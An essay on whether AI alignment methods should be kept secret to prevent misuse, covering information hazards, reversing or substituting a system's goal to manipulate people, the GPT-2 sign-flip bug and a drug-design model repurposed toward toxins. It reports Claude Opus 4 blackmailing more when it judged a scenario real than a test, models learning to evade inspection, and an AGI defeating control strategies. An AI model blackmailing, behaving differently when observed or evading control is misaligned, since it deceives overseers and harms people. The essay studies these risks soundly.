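# Withholding Alignment Methods to Prevent Misuse: Secrecy, Information Hazards and Open Scrutiny

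## What does it mean to withhold an alignment method, and what is the argument for it?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals, or respect the limits, that people intend. Alignment researchers mostly publish openly, as computer scientists usually do, so anyone can read their papers and often run their code. Some of them think at least some of this work should not be published. One worry is manipulation, which means influencing people by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide, without giving them reasons or accurate information. An AI system needs to know a lot about people to serve their interests well, and someone with other aims could use the same knowledge against them. If so, the mathematics of such methods should perhaps stay private, though outsiders would then be unable to check it.

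### Alignment and formal methods

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) uses "alignment" to mean the extent to which AI systems "act in a way that the developer intended". Much of the dispute over secrecy arises because the developer's intentions may not be good.

Most alignment work on chatbots is empirical. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used technique, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the chatbot is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The goal is implicit in the second model's parameters rather than written down.

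A formal method starts from the other end, with a statement in mathematics that is precise enough to program or to prove things about. (Computer scientists usually keep the phrase "formal methods" for software verification, which means proving that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. That is one kind of formal method in the wider sense.) The simplest case is a system that looks at its possible actions and takes the one with the highest expected value:

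chosen action = the action a that maximises Σₒ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here P(o | a) is the system's estimate of the probability of outcome o if it takes action a, and the value function V scores how good each outcome is. Suppose a system reminds a patient to take a daily pill. It can send a message in the morning, send one in the evening or stay silent, and it estimates the probability that the patient takes the pill as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 respectively. If V is 1 for a pill taken and 0 for a pill missed, these probabilities are also the expected values, so the system sends the morning message.

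Because the rule is exact, a mathematician can prove that if the estimates are right, no other action available to the system scores higher on V. The proof doesn't show whether V accurately describes what the patient wants, and a patient whom the pill makes ill may have good reasons to skip it.

Serious proposals are much harder to state. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson build from scratch the mathematics of a single goal for an AI system to pursue, but they claim only to have most of the critical details in place.

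Withholding a method like this means keeping some or all of it from outsiders. The withheld part is its closed core. In the pill example, the owners could publish V, so that everyone can see what the system is for, and withhold P, the response model, which predicts how people will react to what the system does. Or they could publish P, withhold V, and ask the public to take the goal on trust. People who say that a method "is secret" may mean either, and the two need quite different justifications.

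### Information hazards

The usual vocabulary for harmful truths comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or possible spread of true "information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The harm can be of any size, even as minor as learning the end of a film too early. Bostrom set out to catalogue these harms and deliberately did not weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. Calling an alignment method an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to publish it.

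The catalogue sorts hazards in two ways. One is by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no specifics, since the idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough for a capable physicist. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent fact that was already public. Bostrom's other forms are bad examples that people imitate, actions that reveal something about the person who performs them, and presentations so vivid that they set off harmful states of mind. An alignment method can pose several of these hazards at once. Its equations and fitted numbers are data, and the plan of steering a system by a response model is an idea. A public notice that a group is hiding its mathematics because it would work well for manipulation creates an attention hazard. Bostrom warned that an adversary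 who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is worth having. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Bostrom also sorted hazards by their effects, including adversarial risks, damage to markets, errors of reasoning and failures of computer systems. In his scheme, an enemy hazard is the risk that an adversary grows stronger by learning something. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field produces capabilities with bad consequences, whoever holds them.

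People who argue for secrecy about alignment have at least three harms in mind, and a policy that works against one can be useless against another. The manipulation argument is about misuse by people. Guest and colleagues discuss a form of it called the "bad principal problem", in which better alignment makes harm easier if the person to whom a system is aligned wants to do harm. They also give an example in which the result depended on what the model was trained to do. OpenAI used human feedback to train GPT-4 first to be as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to be harmless. A tester who posed as an anti-AI radical when using the earlier version received a suggestion to assassinate leaders of the field, with names and reasons.

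Alignment research can also speed up AI progress in general, including progress towards systems that nobody can yet control. Guest and colleagues call this the "relative progress problem" because they care about how fast safeguards advance compared with capabilities. More obedient systems are more useful, and an insight into how models work may help someone build a stronger model. A well-meaning engineer at a rival laboratory can cause this harm as easily as a fraudster can.

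AI systems themselves might also exploit published methods, since they learn from text that people put online. *When Publishing Safety Research Makes AI More Dangerous*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that published accounts of failed models, and of the tests that exposed them, teach later models how to pass inspection. It cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which the model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 6.5% of cases when it judged the scenario to be a test, and in 55.1% when it judged the scenario to be real. The gap shows why it matters whether a model can recognise a test, but it is not evidence that the model learned to do so from alignment papers. *Don't talk about the AGI control problem*, a summary of an article in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, considers future artificial general intelligence (AGI) and offers two arguments for silence: a hostile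 AGI could use published control strategies to defeat them, and open talk of controlling it might make humanity look like a threat. It holds that both arguments survive the objections to them, though they extend less directly to alignment, and it leaves open whether anyone should adopt the policy.

These worries call for different remedies. If the worry is what models learn, keeping certain documents out of training data might be enough, and people could still read them. Preventing manipulation requires keeping the documents from advertisers, governments and swindlers, who are a far larger and less clearly defined group of readers.

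Withholding a method for commercial reasons is different from withholding it to prevent misuse. A company may hide its alignment method because the method makes its product better. Bostrom calls the risk to the firm that owns such information an intellectual property hazard. From outside, commercial secrecy can look like caution about misuse, and a company may have both motives. Patents offer one way to tell them apart. A patent protects the owner against competitors by disclosing the invention to everyone, so it can solve a commercial problem but can only worsen the risk of misuse. A firm that seeks a patent on a method while calling the details too dangerous to publish would need to explain why it is willing to disclose them in the patent.

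### Degrees of withholding

Secrecy comes in degrees, and a group can apply different ones to different parts of the same method.

| Degree | What outsiders get | What may still reach a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | Nothing, perhaps not even news that the method exists | Leaks, stolen files, what former staff remember |
| Result without method | A claim, such as "we can prove that this system never does X" | The knowledge that it is possible |
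| Managed access | The method, for approved people under stated conditions | Whatever an approved reader passes on |
| Delayed release | The method, after a set time or event | All of it, later |
| Full publication | The method | All of it, now |

Full secrecy is hard to achieve, partly because an insight can be small enough for someone to memorise and take elsewhere. RAND, the American policy research organisation, describes five levels of security for protecting algorithmic insights, each matched to attackers of a different capability. Its researchers stress that people are a large part of what an attacker can target, so an organisation has to split knowledge between teams, and that the higher levels of security involve trade-offs.

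Announcing a result without the method is a compromise that can still help others reproduce the result. In his catalogue of information hazards, Bostrom notes that showing a thing can be done is sometimes the most valuable part, because others then know that the search is worth funding.

To address the relative progress problem, Guest and colleagues recommend that researchers consider sharing some "dual-use" findings, which can serve both good and bad ends, only with groups that work on reducing AI risks. They suggest national AI safety institutes as intermediaries for this managed access. To counter bad principals, they instead propose keeping malicious actors away from large computing clusters, limiting the open release of the most powerful models, and deterring misuse or reducing its effects by other means.

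The argument for delay is that owners can always publish a secret method later but can never recall one they have published. This is a good reason to stop and think before releasing anything, but a much weaker reason to withhold a method indefinitely.

### The argument for secrecy

No alignment group seems to have said that it keeps its mathematics private because the method could be reversed and used for manipulation. The closest case is Orthogonal, a small organisation that works on formal goals for AI. Its founder, Tamsin Leake, promised in *Orthogonal* "significant caution with regards to AI capability exfohazards", meaning information that does harm once it spreads beyond the people who first hold it. Leake took the internal sharing policy of Conjecture, another alignment organisation, as a precedent. But Orthogonal's concern was faster AI progress, and it still published the mathematics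 of QACI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley began keeping some of its findings private amid rising worries about human-level AI, according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

The argument in the following form is therefore a reconstruction from more general statements.

1. The method can be reversed: someone who has it can turn it from serving people to manipulating them, by making the system minimise V or by putting another goal in V's place.
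2. Publication would give manipulators real uplift, meaning abilities that they would not have had anyway, and defenders could not use the same publication to offset it.
3. Withholding would keep the method from manipulators for a useful length of time.
4. The harm avoided exceeds what is lost when outsiders cannot scrutinise the method.

If all four hold, the owners should withhold it.

The first premise has the most support in print. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call alignment methods "purpose-agnostic tools" and show how each of the main ones could serve censorship or manipulation. They cite China's internet regulator, which reportedly requires AI companies to prepare a set of 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The same technique stops a chatbot from explaining how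 to make a bomb. West and Aydin (2024), in *The AI Alignment Paradox*, add that the better a model is aligned, the easier it may be to turn to opposing values. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a forum essay, makes the bleakest claim, that a solution to alignment in the wrong hands would be much worse than human extinction. These general claims make the first premise plausible but don't prove it, since none of them comes from taking a formal method for serving people's interests and actually making it work against them.

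Ball and Hackemann also reach the opposite policy from the same starting point. The misusers they have in mind are governments and the companies that train the models, which already have the methods. So they ask for disclosure of alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Secrecy can only work against outsiders, so if the most likely manipulator is the model's owner, or a state with power over the owner, withholding the methods hides the misuse without preventing any of it.

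The remaining premises fit into a rough sum. Let u be the extra harm per year that manipulators would do with a published method, after subtracting whatever defenders gain from reading it. Let s be the yearly cost of mistakes that outside readers would have caught, C the one-off cost of setting up the secrecy, and T the number of years before the method leaks or someone else discovers it. Withholding pays if

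(u − s) × T > C

If, for example, u is 5, s is 3 and C is 4, secrecy has to last more than two years to be worthwhile. If s is larger than u, keeping the secret longer does more damage. Real harms do not arrive at a steady yearly rate, and nobody seems to have measured u or s for any alignment method. But the calculation shows that the argument for secrecy can still fail on the fourth premise even if the first three are true.

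If all four hold, the owners have a method which they believe serves people's interests, but nobody else can read it, so it is hard for outsiders to trust the result. Bostrom noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and he quoted the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on insiders whose main source of power is access to secrets. Even if the owners are honest, somebody who sees only the pill system's messages cannot tell whether it maximises the patient's health or the manufacturer's sales, as long as both goals favour a reminder in the morning.

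## Can a method for serving people's interests be reversed to manipulate them?

The pill system could promote the patient's health or the manufacturer's sales because its goal is set in one part, which its owner can change without changing the rest. Any system that chooses its actions this way consists of a value function V, a response model P and an optimiser, which searches the available actions for the one with the highest expected score. How easily someone could turn the method against people depends on which of these parts they would have to change and which they could not build themselves.

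### An example with two loans

In the pill example both goals favoured the same message, but they often conflict. Suppose a borrower must choose between two loans. Loan A is worth 10 to her and 1 to the lender, while Loan B is worth −5 to her and 8 to the lender. Before she decides, an AI system on the lender's website can show her a plain table comparing the loans, a neutral message, or an urgent message pressing her to act at once. The response model estimates how likely she is to choose A after each one.

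| What the system shows | Probability that she chooses A | Expected value to her | Expected value to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison table | 0.7 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Neutral message | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| Urgent message | 0.2 | −2 | 6.6 |

The comparison table has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5 for her and 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.1 for the lender. A system that maximises V, her value, shows her the table. A system that maximises −V shows her the urgent message, and so does one that maximises the lender's profit. All three systems use the same response model and optimiser.

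The manipulation can be measured. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) suggests that a system manipulates someone when it pushes them into situations where they act very badly by the standard of their own preferences. The best this borrower could do is 10, by choosing A for certain. The table leaves her 4.5 short of that on average, and the urgent message leaves her 12 short. On this measure, manipulation is a matter of degree, and even the honest table scores above zero.

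The example also gives a rough price for the response model. A lender who had no idea how borrowers react, and who picked one of the three displays at random, would make about 4.7 per borrower, and the borrower would gain 2. With the response model the lender makes 6.6 and she loses 2. (Anyone who has worked in sales would guess that urgency helps to sell the worse loan, so the real gain from P would be smaller.)

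### Reversing the sign and replacing the goal

Two different changes lead to the urgent message here, and the argument for secrecy tends to run them together.

Sign reversal keeps V and makes the system minimise it. This needs almost nothing that the original authors have not already supplied. The usual measure of how much description an object needs is its Kolmogorov complexity K, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. For any value function,

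K(−V) ≤ K(V) + c

where c is the length of an instruction to multiply by −1. It is the same small number whether V is a pair of loan values or the product of decades of work on what people care about.

Armstrong and Mindermann found another reason the sign is fragile. They studied systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Such a system has to infer both the person's reward function R, which describes what they want, and their planner p, which represents all the rationality and bias that turns wants into actions. For any sensible pair (p, R) there is a second pair, about equally simple, in which the reward is −R and the planner is reversed. This second pair describes somebody who wants the opposite of what they seem to want and is reliably bad at getting it. Both pairs predict the same behaviour, so neither more observation nor a preference for simpler explanations can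 separate them. (The result depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" programming language, which nobody has managed to define.) The builder has to add an assumption, for instance that people mostly choose what is good for them. If a method learns V from behaviour, its sign may therefore depend on a one- or two-line assumption that somebody else could rewrite.

Target substitution replaces V with another goal. The lender can do this with two numbers from its own accounts, 1 and 8, without learning what either loan is worth to the borrower.

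Maximising −V and maximising profit lead to different choices when hurting the borrower earns the lender nothing. Suppose there is also a loan C from a loan shark, worth −20 to her and nothing to the lender, and a fourth message that is certain to send her there. The system that maximises −V would use that message, since its score is 20. The system that maximises profit would ignore it and keep showing the urgent message. Far more people want borrowers' money than want borrowers to be as badly off as possible, so replacing V with profit is the likelier form of misuse, and keeping V secret does less to prevent it than to prevent reversal.

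### The response model

Whichever change a misuser makes, they still need to predict how people will react. Two sets of experiments on real people used a model of how people respond, an optimiser and a goal that could be replaced.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, began with records of 484 people playing a simple game. On each turn a player chose one of two squares and then saw a smiling face, which meant a reward, or a sad one. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the players' next choices. They then trained a second program, which they called the adversary, to make players favour one of the squares by deciding in advance which squares would give a reward on each turn. They trained it only on the neural network, because training it directly on people would have taken far too many games.

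The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, but it could choose when. It placed the target square's rewards on turns when the player was likely to choose that square, and the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose it. When 157 new people played, they chose the target square 70% of the time, against the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The neural network chose it 76.4% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues point out that the same framework can serve cooperative ends, and in a game about sharing money they trained one version to produce fair outcomes.

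In this study, the researchers built the response model from ordinary play, before any adversary existed. So a response model built for harmless reasons can already be good enough for steering.

The second experiment is closer to the loan website. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, by Li and Yin, studied people who made judgements with help from an AI system, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. The system gave a recommendation and an explanation that showed how much each fact about the person had counted. Li and Yin trained a model of how people respond to such advice, using between 42 and 80 participants for each of four tasks. The model predicted participants' decisions with 65% to 79% accuracy. Li and Yin then searched for altered explanations that would push people towards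 an answer the researchers had chosen, without changing the recommendation.

The altered explanations improved people's decisions in most of the tasks when the target was benign. When the target was hostile, such as judging men to be high earners and women to be low earners, the same response models made people's decisions significantly less fair. Only the target differed between the helpful and harmful versions. Participants generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations, but they were paid volunteers with little at stake, and people might be more careful about their own mortgage.

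If serving people and manipulating them share only the response model, P, the owners of a method could compromise by publishing the goal, V, and withholding P. Outsiders could then read and debate the goal, and a would-be manipulator would learn only that the borrower prefers a cheaper loan, which they would already know.

This has two difficulties. First, V and P may overlap. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, a reward function and a planner together produce a person's behaviour, so a response model built that way contains the person's values as one of its two parts. Someone with a detailed V could add a textbook model of human bias and obtain a rough P. Second, V could be used for extortion, because a full account of what a person values includes what they would do almost anything to avoid. Neither difficulty matters much in the case of the two loans, but when V is a detailed model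 of one person's hopes and fears, it may be as sensitive as P.

### Keeping a system far from its opposite

Some alignment researchers worried about how close V is to −V long before anyone proposed hiding the mathematics from swindlers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that the design of an AGI should be far from any design that would produce an outcome worse than the quick death of everyone. Distance here means roughly how many things would have to go wrong. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* sets out this principle, using "hyperexistential risk" to mean the risk of such an outcome.

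An AGI that contained a complete and correct V would break this rule. If one sign were flipped, the AGI would seek out the worst possible world and could use V to identify it precisely. Even with the right sign, an AGI open to blackmail would be in danger, because the most effective threat against it could be worked out from V.

Adding a decoy to an AGI's goal would probably not protect against a flipped sign, according to Arbital. The decoy is a term W added to the original goal V, giving U = V + W. W ranks paper bearing a certain meaningless string of characters as the worst thing in the universe, far worse than any torture. If the sign flipped, the AGI would fill the universe with this paper, which is no worse than other ways of destroying it. But a capable AGI would notice that nobody would ever produce the paper if U didn't mention it. The simplest way to prevent the paper from being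 made is therefore to leave W out of its successor's goal, which removes the decoy. In a variant, W instead penalizes an event that would occasionally happen anyway, with only enough weight to justify a small effort to prevent it.

Arbital's preferred safeguard is to leave the information out of the machine. An early AGI would carry out limited tasks, avoid large effects on the world unless its operators had approved them, and never contain a full description of human values. In particular, it would not distinguish death from fates worse than death, and people labelling examples for it would label both "bad". With the sign flipped, the machine might kill everyone but would be unable to identify anything worse. Arbital acknowledges that this approach cannot work for ordinary catastrophes, because any machine powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it.

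In the loan example, the safeguard amounts to recording only that A is good and that B and C are bad. A system with its sign reversed would then steer the borrower away from A but would have no reason to steer her to C, the loan shark, over B. However, if A became unavailable, the correct version would have no reason to steer her from C to B either. One commenter on Arbital similarly complained that an AI built this way would have no preference between a catastrophe and something much worse. Another doubted that the separation is possible at all, because a system has to compare pain with its absence to learn that people value being free of it.

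OpenAI has had an accident of the kind that Yudkowsky's principle addresses, on a small scale. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages of text in a style that human raters liked. They fitted a reward model r to the raters' choices and then trained GPT-2 to maximise

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

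where π is the probability that the model in training gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gives to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The last term punishes the model for drifting away from natural language.

When Ziegler and colleagues revised their code, they introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty meant to keep the model's output close to natural language. They don't spell out the algebra, but they report that the model still wrote natural language, as if the penalty's sign had flipped twice and so ended up unchanged. In effect, the model was trained to maximise the negative of the reward while staying fluent. The instructions told raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, however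 innocent the passage it had to continue. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They later suggested that raters should be able to stop a run, as any worker on a Toyota production line can by pulling a cord.

This is the clearest case of sign reversal in a working alignment method. It supports Yudkowsky's worry because the raters' instructions had marked one kind of text as especially bad, which gave a system that minimised their approval a specific target. The case also shows that a reversed goal needs the rest of the method to work, since without the penalty that kept the text fluent, the system would probably have produced harmless nonsense.

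None of this does much against someone who means to cause harm. Arbital's safeguard removes information from V so that a single error cannot lead to a terrible outcome, but a person can make as many changes as they like, including writing "C = −20" back into the program. The safeguard doesn't hinder a lender who only wants to sell loan B, since that doesn't require the original V. It would hinder a sadist who did need the original V, because a whole theory of human suffering would be hard to put back.

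### Can someone point the method at any goal?

*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, a forum essay which holds that solving alignment could be worse than extinction, argues in general terms that someone could deliberately reverse an alignment method. Its author, Thane Ruthenis, starts from the orthogonality thesis, the idea that an AI system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. If that is right, a method that reliably makes an AGI pursue the flourishing of all conscious beings would also reliably make it pursue anything else.

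*Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards* treats alignment as writing human preferences into a machine bit by bit, where better tools let people write more bits. Specifying a perfect world takes many thousands of bits, and specifying a hell takes about as many because it is the same request with the sign flipped. So anyone whose tools are good enough to build a hell could almost certainly build the perfect world instead, while anyone with worse tools gets an AI with more or less random preferences, which kills people quickly. Ruthenis concludes that building a hell by accident is extremely unlikely and that the danger lies in who chooses the goal.

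The GPT-2 error weakens the reassuring half of this argument. The researchers had tools that worked well and wanted a good outcome, but a coding mistake still produced the opposite. One could reply that nobody would leave the most important program in history running overnight without checks, but that depends on how the project is managed, not on how small a change in the code would reverse the result.

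Counting bits also understates the danger from ordinary greed. The exact opposite of human values takes as many bits to specify as the values themselves, but "increase the balance of this account" takes far fewer. Someone who could not specify a perfect world, or its opposite, might still be able to specify a fraud. Formal methods may be worse than others in this respect, because a method that accepts any goal in the right notation makes a short selfish goal easier to use than the long benevolent one it was meant for.

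Some readers of the essay thought the method might not be so general. If AI systems pick up human values by default, because they learn from what people write, developers could have an aligned system without a tool for aiming it at other targets. Ruthenis conceded that the argument should have mentioned this, but noted that even the article that introduced the idea gave it only about a 10% chance. The evidence from current chatbots mostly supports Ruthenis. Ball and Hackemann showed that governments and companies already use ordinary alignment techniques for censorship.

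### A reversed drug-design system

The best-known deliberate reversal comes from chemistry. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described it in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022, and Ekins has since described, in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, how the article came out. Urbina and Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American firm that used AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that studies protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited the firm to a conference to talk about how someone could misuse its technology, a question the team had never considered.

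The firm's software generated molecules and scored them. It normally rewarded a predicted useful effect on the body and penalized predicted toxicity. The team changed it to reward both. In less than six hours, it produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the team's threshold. These included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic.

This change falls somewhere between the two kinds in the loan example. The team reversed the sign of one term of V and kept the other terms because they made the results more relevant to the new purpose. Reversing the sign of all of V would have penalised the useful effect too. Someone adapting an alignment method would probably also keep whatever parts of V suited them.

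This case is also a counterexample to any simple rule that owners may publish V as long as they withhold P. The dangerous knowledge here was how to predict toxicity, and that belongs to V, which scores outcomes. A drug company has to know what poisons people in order to avoid it. In the loan example, V is trivial and the valuable part is the knowledge of how people react to pressure. So there seems to be no general rule for which component to hide. The owners would have to ask which part contains something a misuser lacks and couldn't easily get elsewhere.

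By that standard the drug-design team had little to hide. Their training data came from a public database, and their software was based on open-source programs and resembled them. They still withheld the details of how they had scored the molecules, though the journal's reviewers could see them. The Swiss laboratory read the article before the team submitted it. Ekins recalls that the editor and reviewers then cut details beyond those the team had already left out, and that publication took five months. Readers learned that the reversal works and how little time it took, but not how to repeat it exactly. Ekins says the article led to a telephone call from the FBI, invitations to brief governments and a great deal of press coverage. He still asks whether the team should have done the work at all.

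All 40,000 molecules were predictions, and the team decided not to narrow the list any further or test anything, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told the magazine that in past programmes, things that looked possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development. The gap between design and use is probably narrower for manipulation. A chemist has to make and deliver a substance, whereas a website's operator can show the urgent message to a thousand borrowers, see what they do and correct the predictions the same afternoon.

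### Methods that do not reverse in the same way

Unlike the examples so far, some alignment work has no goal for someone to flip or replace. A software verifier might prove that "for every input x, the output f(x) lies in the permitted set S". The negation, "for some input, the output lies outside S", means only that the program has a fault somewhere. It doesn't give anyone a machine that seeks out harm, and the proof contains no information about how people respond to pressure.

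A bound can even limit the effect of a substituted goal. Suppose a rule prevents the loan system from showing anything with a negative expected value for the borrower. This excludes the urgent message, so a system that maximises the lender's profit shows the neutral message instead, and the borrower's expected value is 2.5 rather than −2. A system that maximises −V also shows the neutral message. If the rule requires an expected value of at least 5, only the comparison table is allowed, so the system shows it whatever its goal is.

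This protection depends on the bound covering the right quantity. In the experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues, the adversary always met the strict requirement to place 25 rewards on each square. A proof that it treated the squares equally would have been correct, but players would still have chosen the target 70% of the time. Li and Yin also had a bound, since each altered explanation had to support the recommendation that the AI system had really made. The rule about the borrower's expected value does better because it refers to her interests. But to apply it, the system needs both V and an accurate P, which are the components that the owners might want to hide. A lender with its own copy of the program can also delete the rule.

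Attackers can also use checking tools. A program that searches for inputs on which a safeguard fails can help an attacker exploit those faults as easily as it helps the owner repair them. A government could use a verifier to prove that a chatbot never mentions a forbidden event, which is another case of target substitution, this time in the specification. But publishing a checking tool does not teach anyone how to influence people, so the manipulation argument gives no reason to keep such work private.

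In *Misalignment or misuse?*, the philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) give the fullest comparison of alignment techniques by their risk of misuse. They argue that a powerful system is extremely hard to misuse if nobody can steer it, so techniques that make a system predictable and obedient remove an obstacle for people with bad aims. They are mainly concerned with catastrophes caused by a future AGI, but they think a milder form of this trade-off between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse might exist for current systems.

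People who worry that alignment methods can be reversed are most concerned about techniques that give fine control over behaviour. In representation engineering, developers find the patterns inside a neural network that correspond to a trait such as honesty and strengthen them. The same procedure can weaken honesty, almost literally by reversing a sign. Another technique is learning from feedback, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback and Anthropic's constitutional AI, where a model judges answers by written principles. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that constitutional AI makes it easier to train "pernicious systems". Corrigibility, or accepting correction from people, carries a similar risk, since a system that lets its operators change its goal can end up with a worse one.

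Whether someone can turn a method to manipulation depends as much on their access to the model as on the technique. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that anyone who can talk to a chatbot can try to trick it into breaking its rules, but retraining it requires at least access to a fine-tuning service, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal workings. Unless the model's weights leak or the company releases them, only the company has that internal access. So an outsider who reads a paper on representation engineering could apply it to an open model but could do little with it to a closed one.

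Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match those of some group now, from dynamic alignment, where they keep matching as the group changes its mind. A static version of the loan system would contain the borrower's values as the numbers +10 and −5, while a dynamic version would contain an instruction to do whatever the client wants. The dynamic version adapts better when her circumstances change, but someone who wants to misuse it only has to change who counts as the client. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect dynamic alignment to allow more elaborate misuse, and static alignment to leave more risk that the system drifts away from what people want. They don't claim to know which kind of alignment current techniques produce.

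In principle, the choice of beneficiaries could solve the problem, because a system that pursues the interests of everyone who matters morally has nobody left to exploit. The loan system, for example, could give weight to the interests of the lender, the borrower and anyone else the loan affects. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept the logic but doubt that it helps much in practice, because someone who can retrain the system can overwrite an inclusive goal as easily as a narrow one.

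They are more hopeful about research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs. This work doesn't choose the system's goal, so it can't be misused as directly, and it makes the system harder to trick. They also recommend AI control, which covers methods for limiting the damage a system could do even if its goals were bad. They propose a programme called "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone detailed control over what a system does. They describe their conclusions as speculative and based on only a few techniques, and they don't think the danger of misuse is enough reason to give up on alignment.

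Even robustness has a drawback, which they mention in a footnote. A perfectly robust system would resist a swindler who tried to change its goal, but it would also resist its own developers if they had chosen the goal badly and tried to correct it.

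## Would publication help manipulators more than those who guard against them?

A method can be easy to reverse and still be safe to publish. A lender that could have built the loan system from textbooks gains nothing from a paper describing it, and neither does a lender that can't understand the paper. Publication does harm only when it gives manipulators substantial help they didn't already have. Even then, the paper may also show regulators, researchers or borrowers how to protect themselves.

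### Who gains from a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to compare these effects. In international relations, the offence-defence balance is how easy attacking is compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe use the idea to ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge would help attackers or defenders more. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a publication that helps attackers more can still be worthwhile for its other benefits.

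How much an attacker gains from a publication depends on whether they would have the knowledge anyway, through rediscovery or from other attackers, and whether they could use it. Their ability to use it depends on whether they would read and understand the publication, how much else they would need, and how readily defensive knowledge converts into an attack. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that a rival group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every group in a field could use it, and they advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

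The people who gain most are therefore in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone": skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. They draw this as a curve, but a formula gives the same idea:

expected uplift to one actor = (1 − q) × a × h

Here q is the chance that the actor would get the knowledge without the publication, a is the chance that they could use it once published, and h is the harm they would then do in a year. With some invented numbers for q and a:

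| Actor | q | a | (1 − q) × a |
|---|---|---|---|
| State propaganda agency | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Medium-sized marketing firm | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Lone swindler | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The marketing firm is by far the most likely to gain something. But if the agency would do ten times as much harm, its expected uplift is 0.9 in the firm's units, nearly twice the firm's 0.48. So it isn't enough to say that a state could probably work out the method itself. Shevlane and Dafoe also make the opposite point, that people who cite the most capable attackers, whom secrecy hardly affects, overlook the many weaker ones.

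The zone also depends on what the owners publish. A scientific insight helps capable people who narrowly missed it, code helps people with less skill, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one. For the loan system, a theorem about choosing messages would interest a few specialists. A program that fits a response model to customer records would be useful to many firms. A response model already fitted to millions of borrowers would take little skill to use. Even publishing only the theorem could eventually lead to harm, because publication often prompts others to write the code.

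The factor least favorable to publishing an alignment method is how easily defensive knowledge can be turned into an attack. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. A method for serving people's interests is at the other extreme, because using it against them may only require reversing the sign of its objective or giving it a new goal.

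Defenders gain from publication if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. How much they gain also depends on how many people would start working on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A website can fix a fault for all its visitors at once, but some remedies require millions of people to change their behavior.

### Why software is a poor guide

People who find a flaw in software usually tell its maker, wait for a repair and then publish. OpenAI borrowed this custom in 2019 when it released GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. Critics replied that attackers would build their own models, that defenders needed something to study, and that secrecy gives poor protection. The last objection is a loose version of Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, that only the key should need to be secret. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 and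 published their version to show that holding it back was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe think the arguments for publication suit software much better than AI. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within weeks, and the fix removes the flaw completely and is installed automatically. Misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that they can't change quickly. Warning the public may not help much either, if people respond by distrusting true information along with the false.

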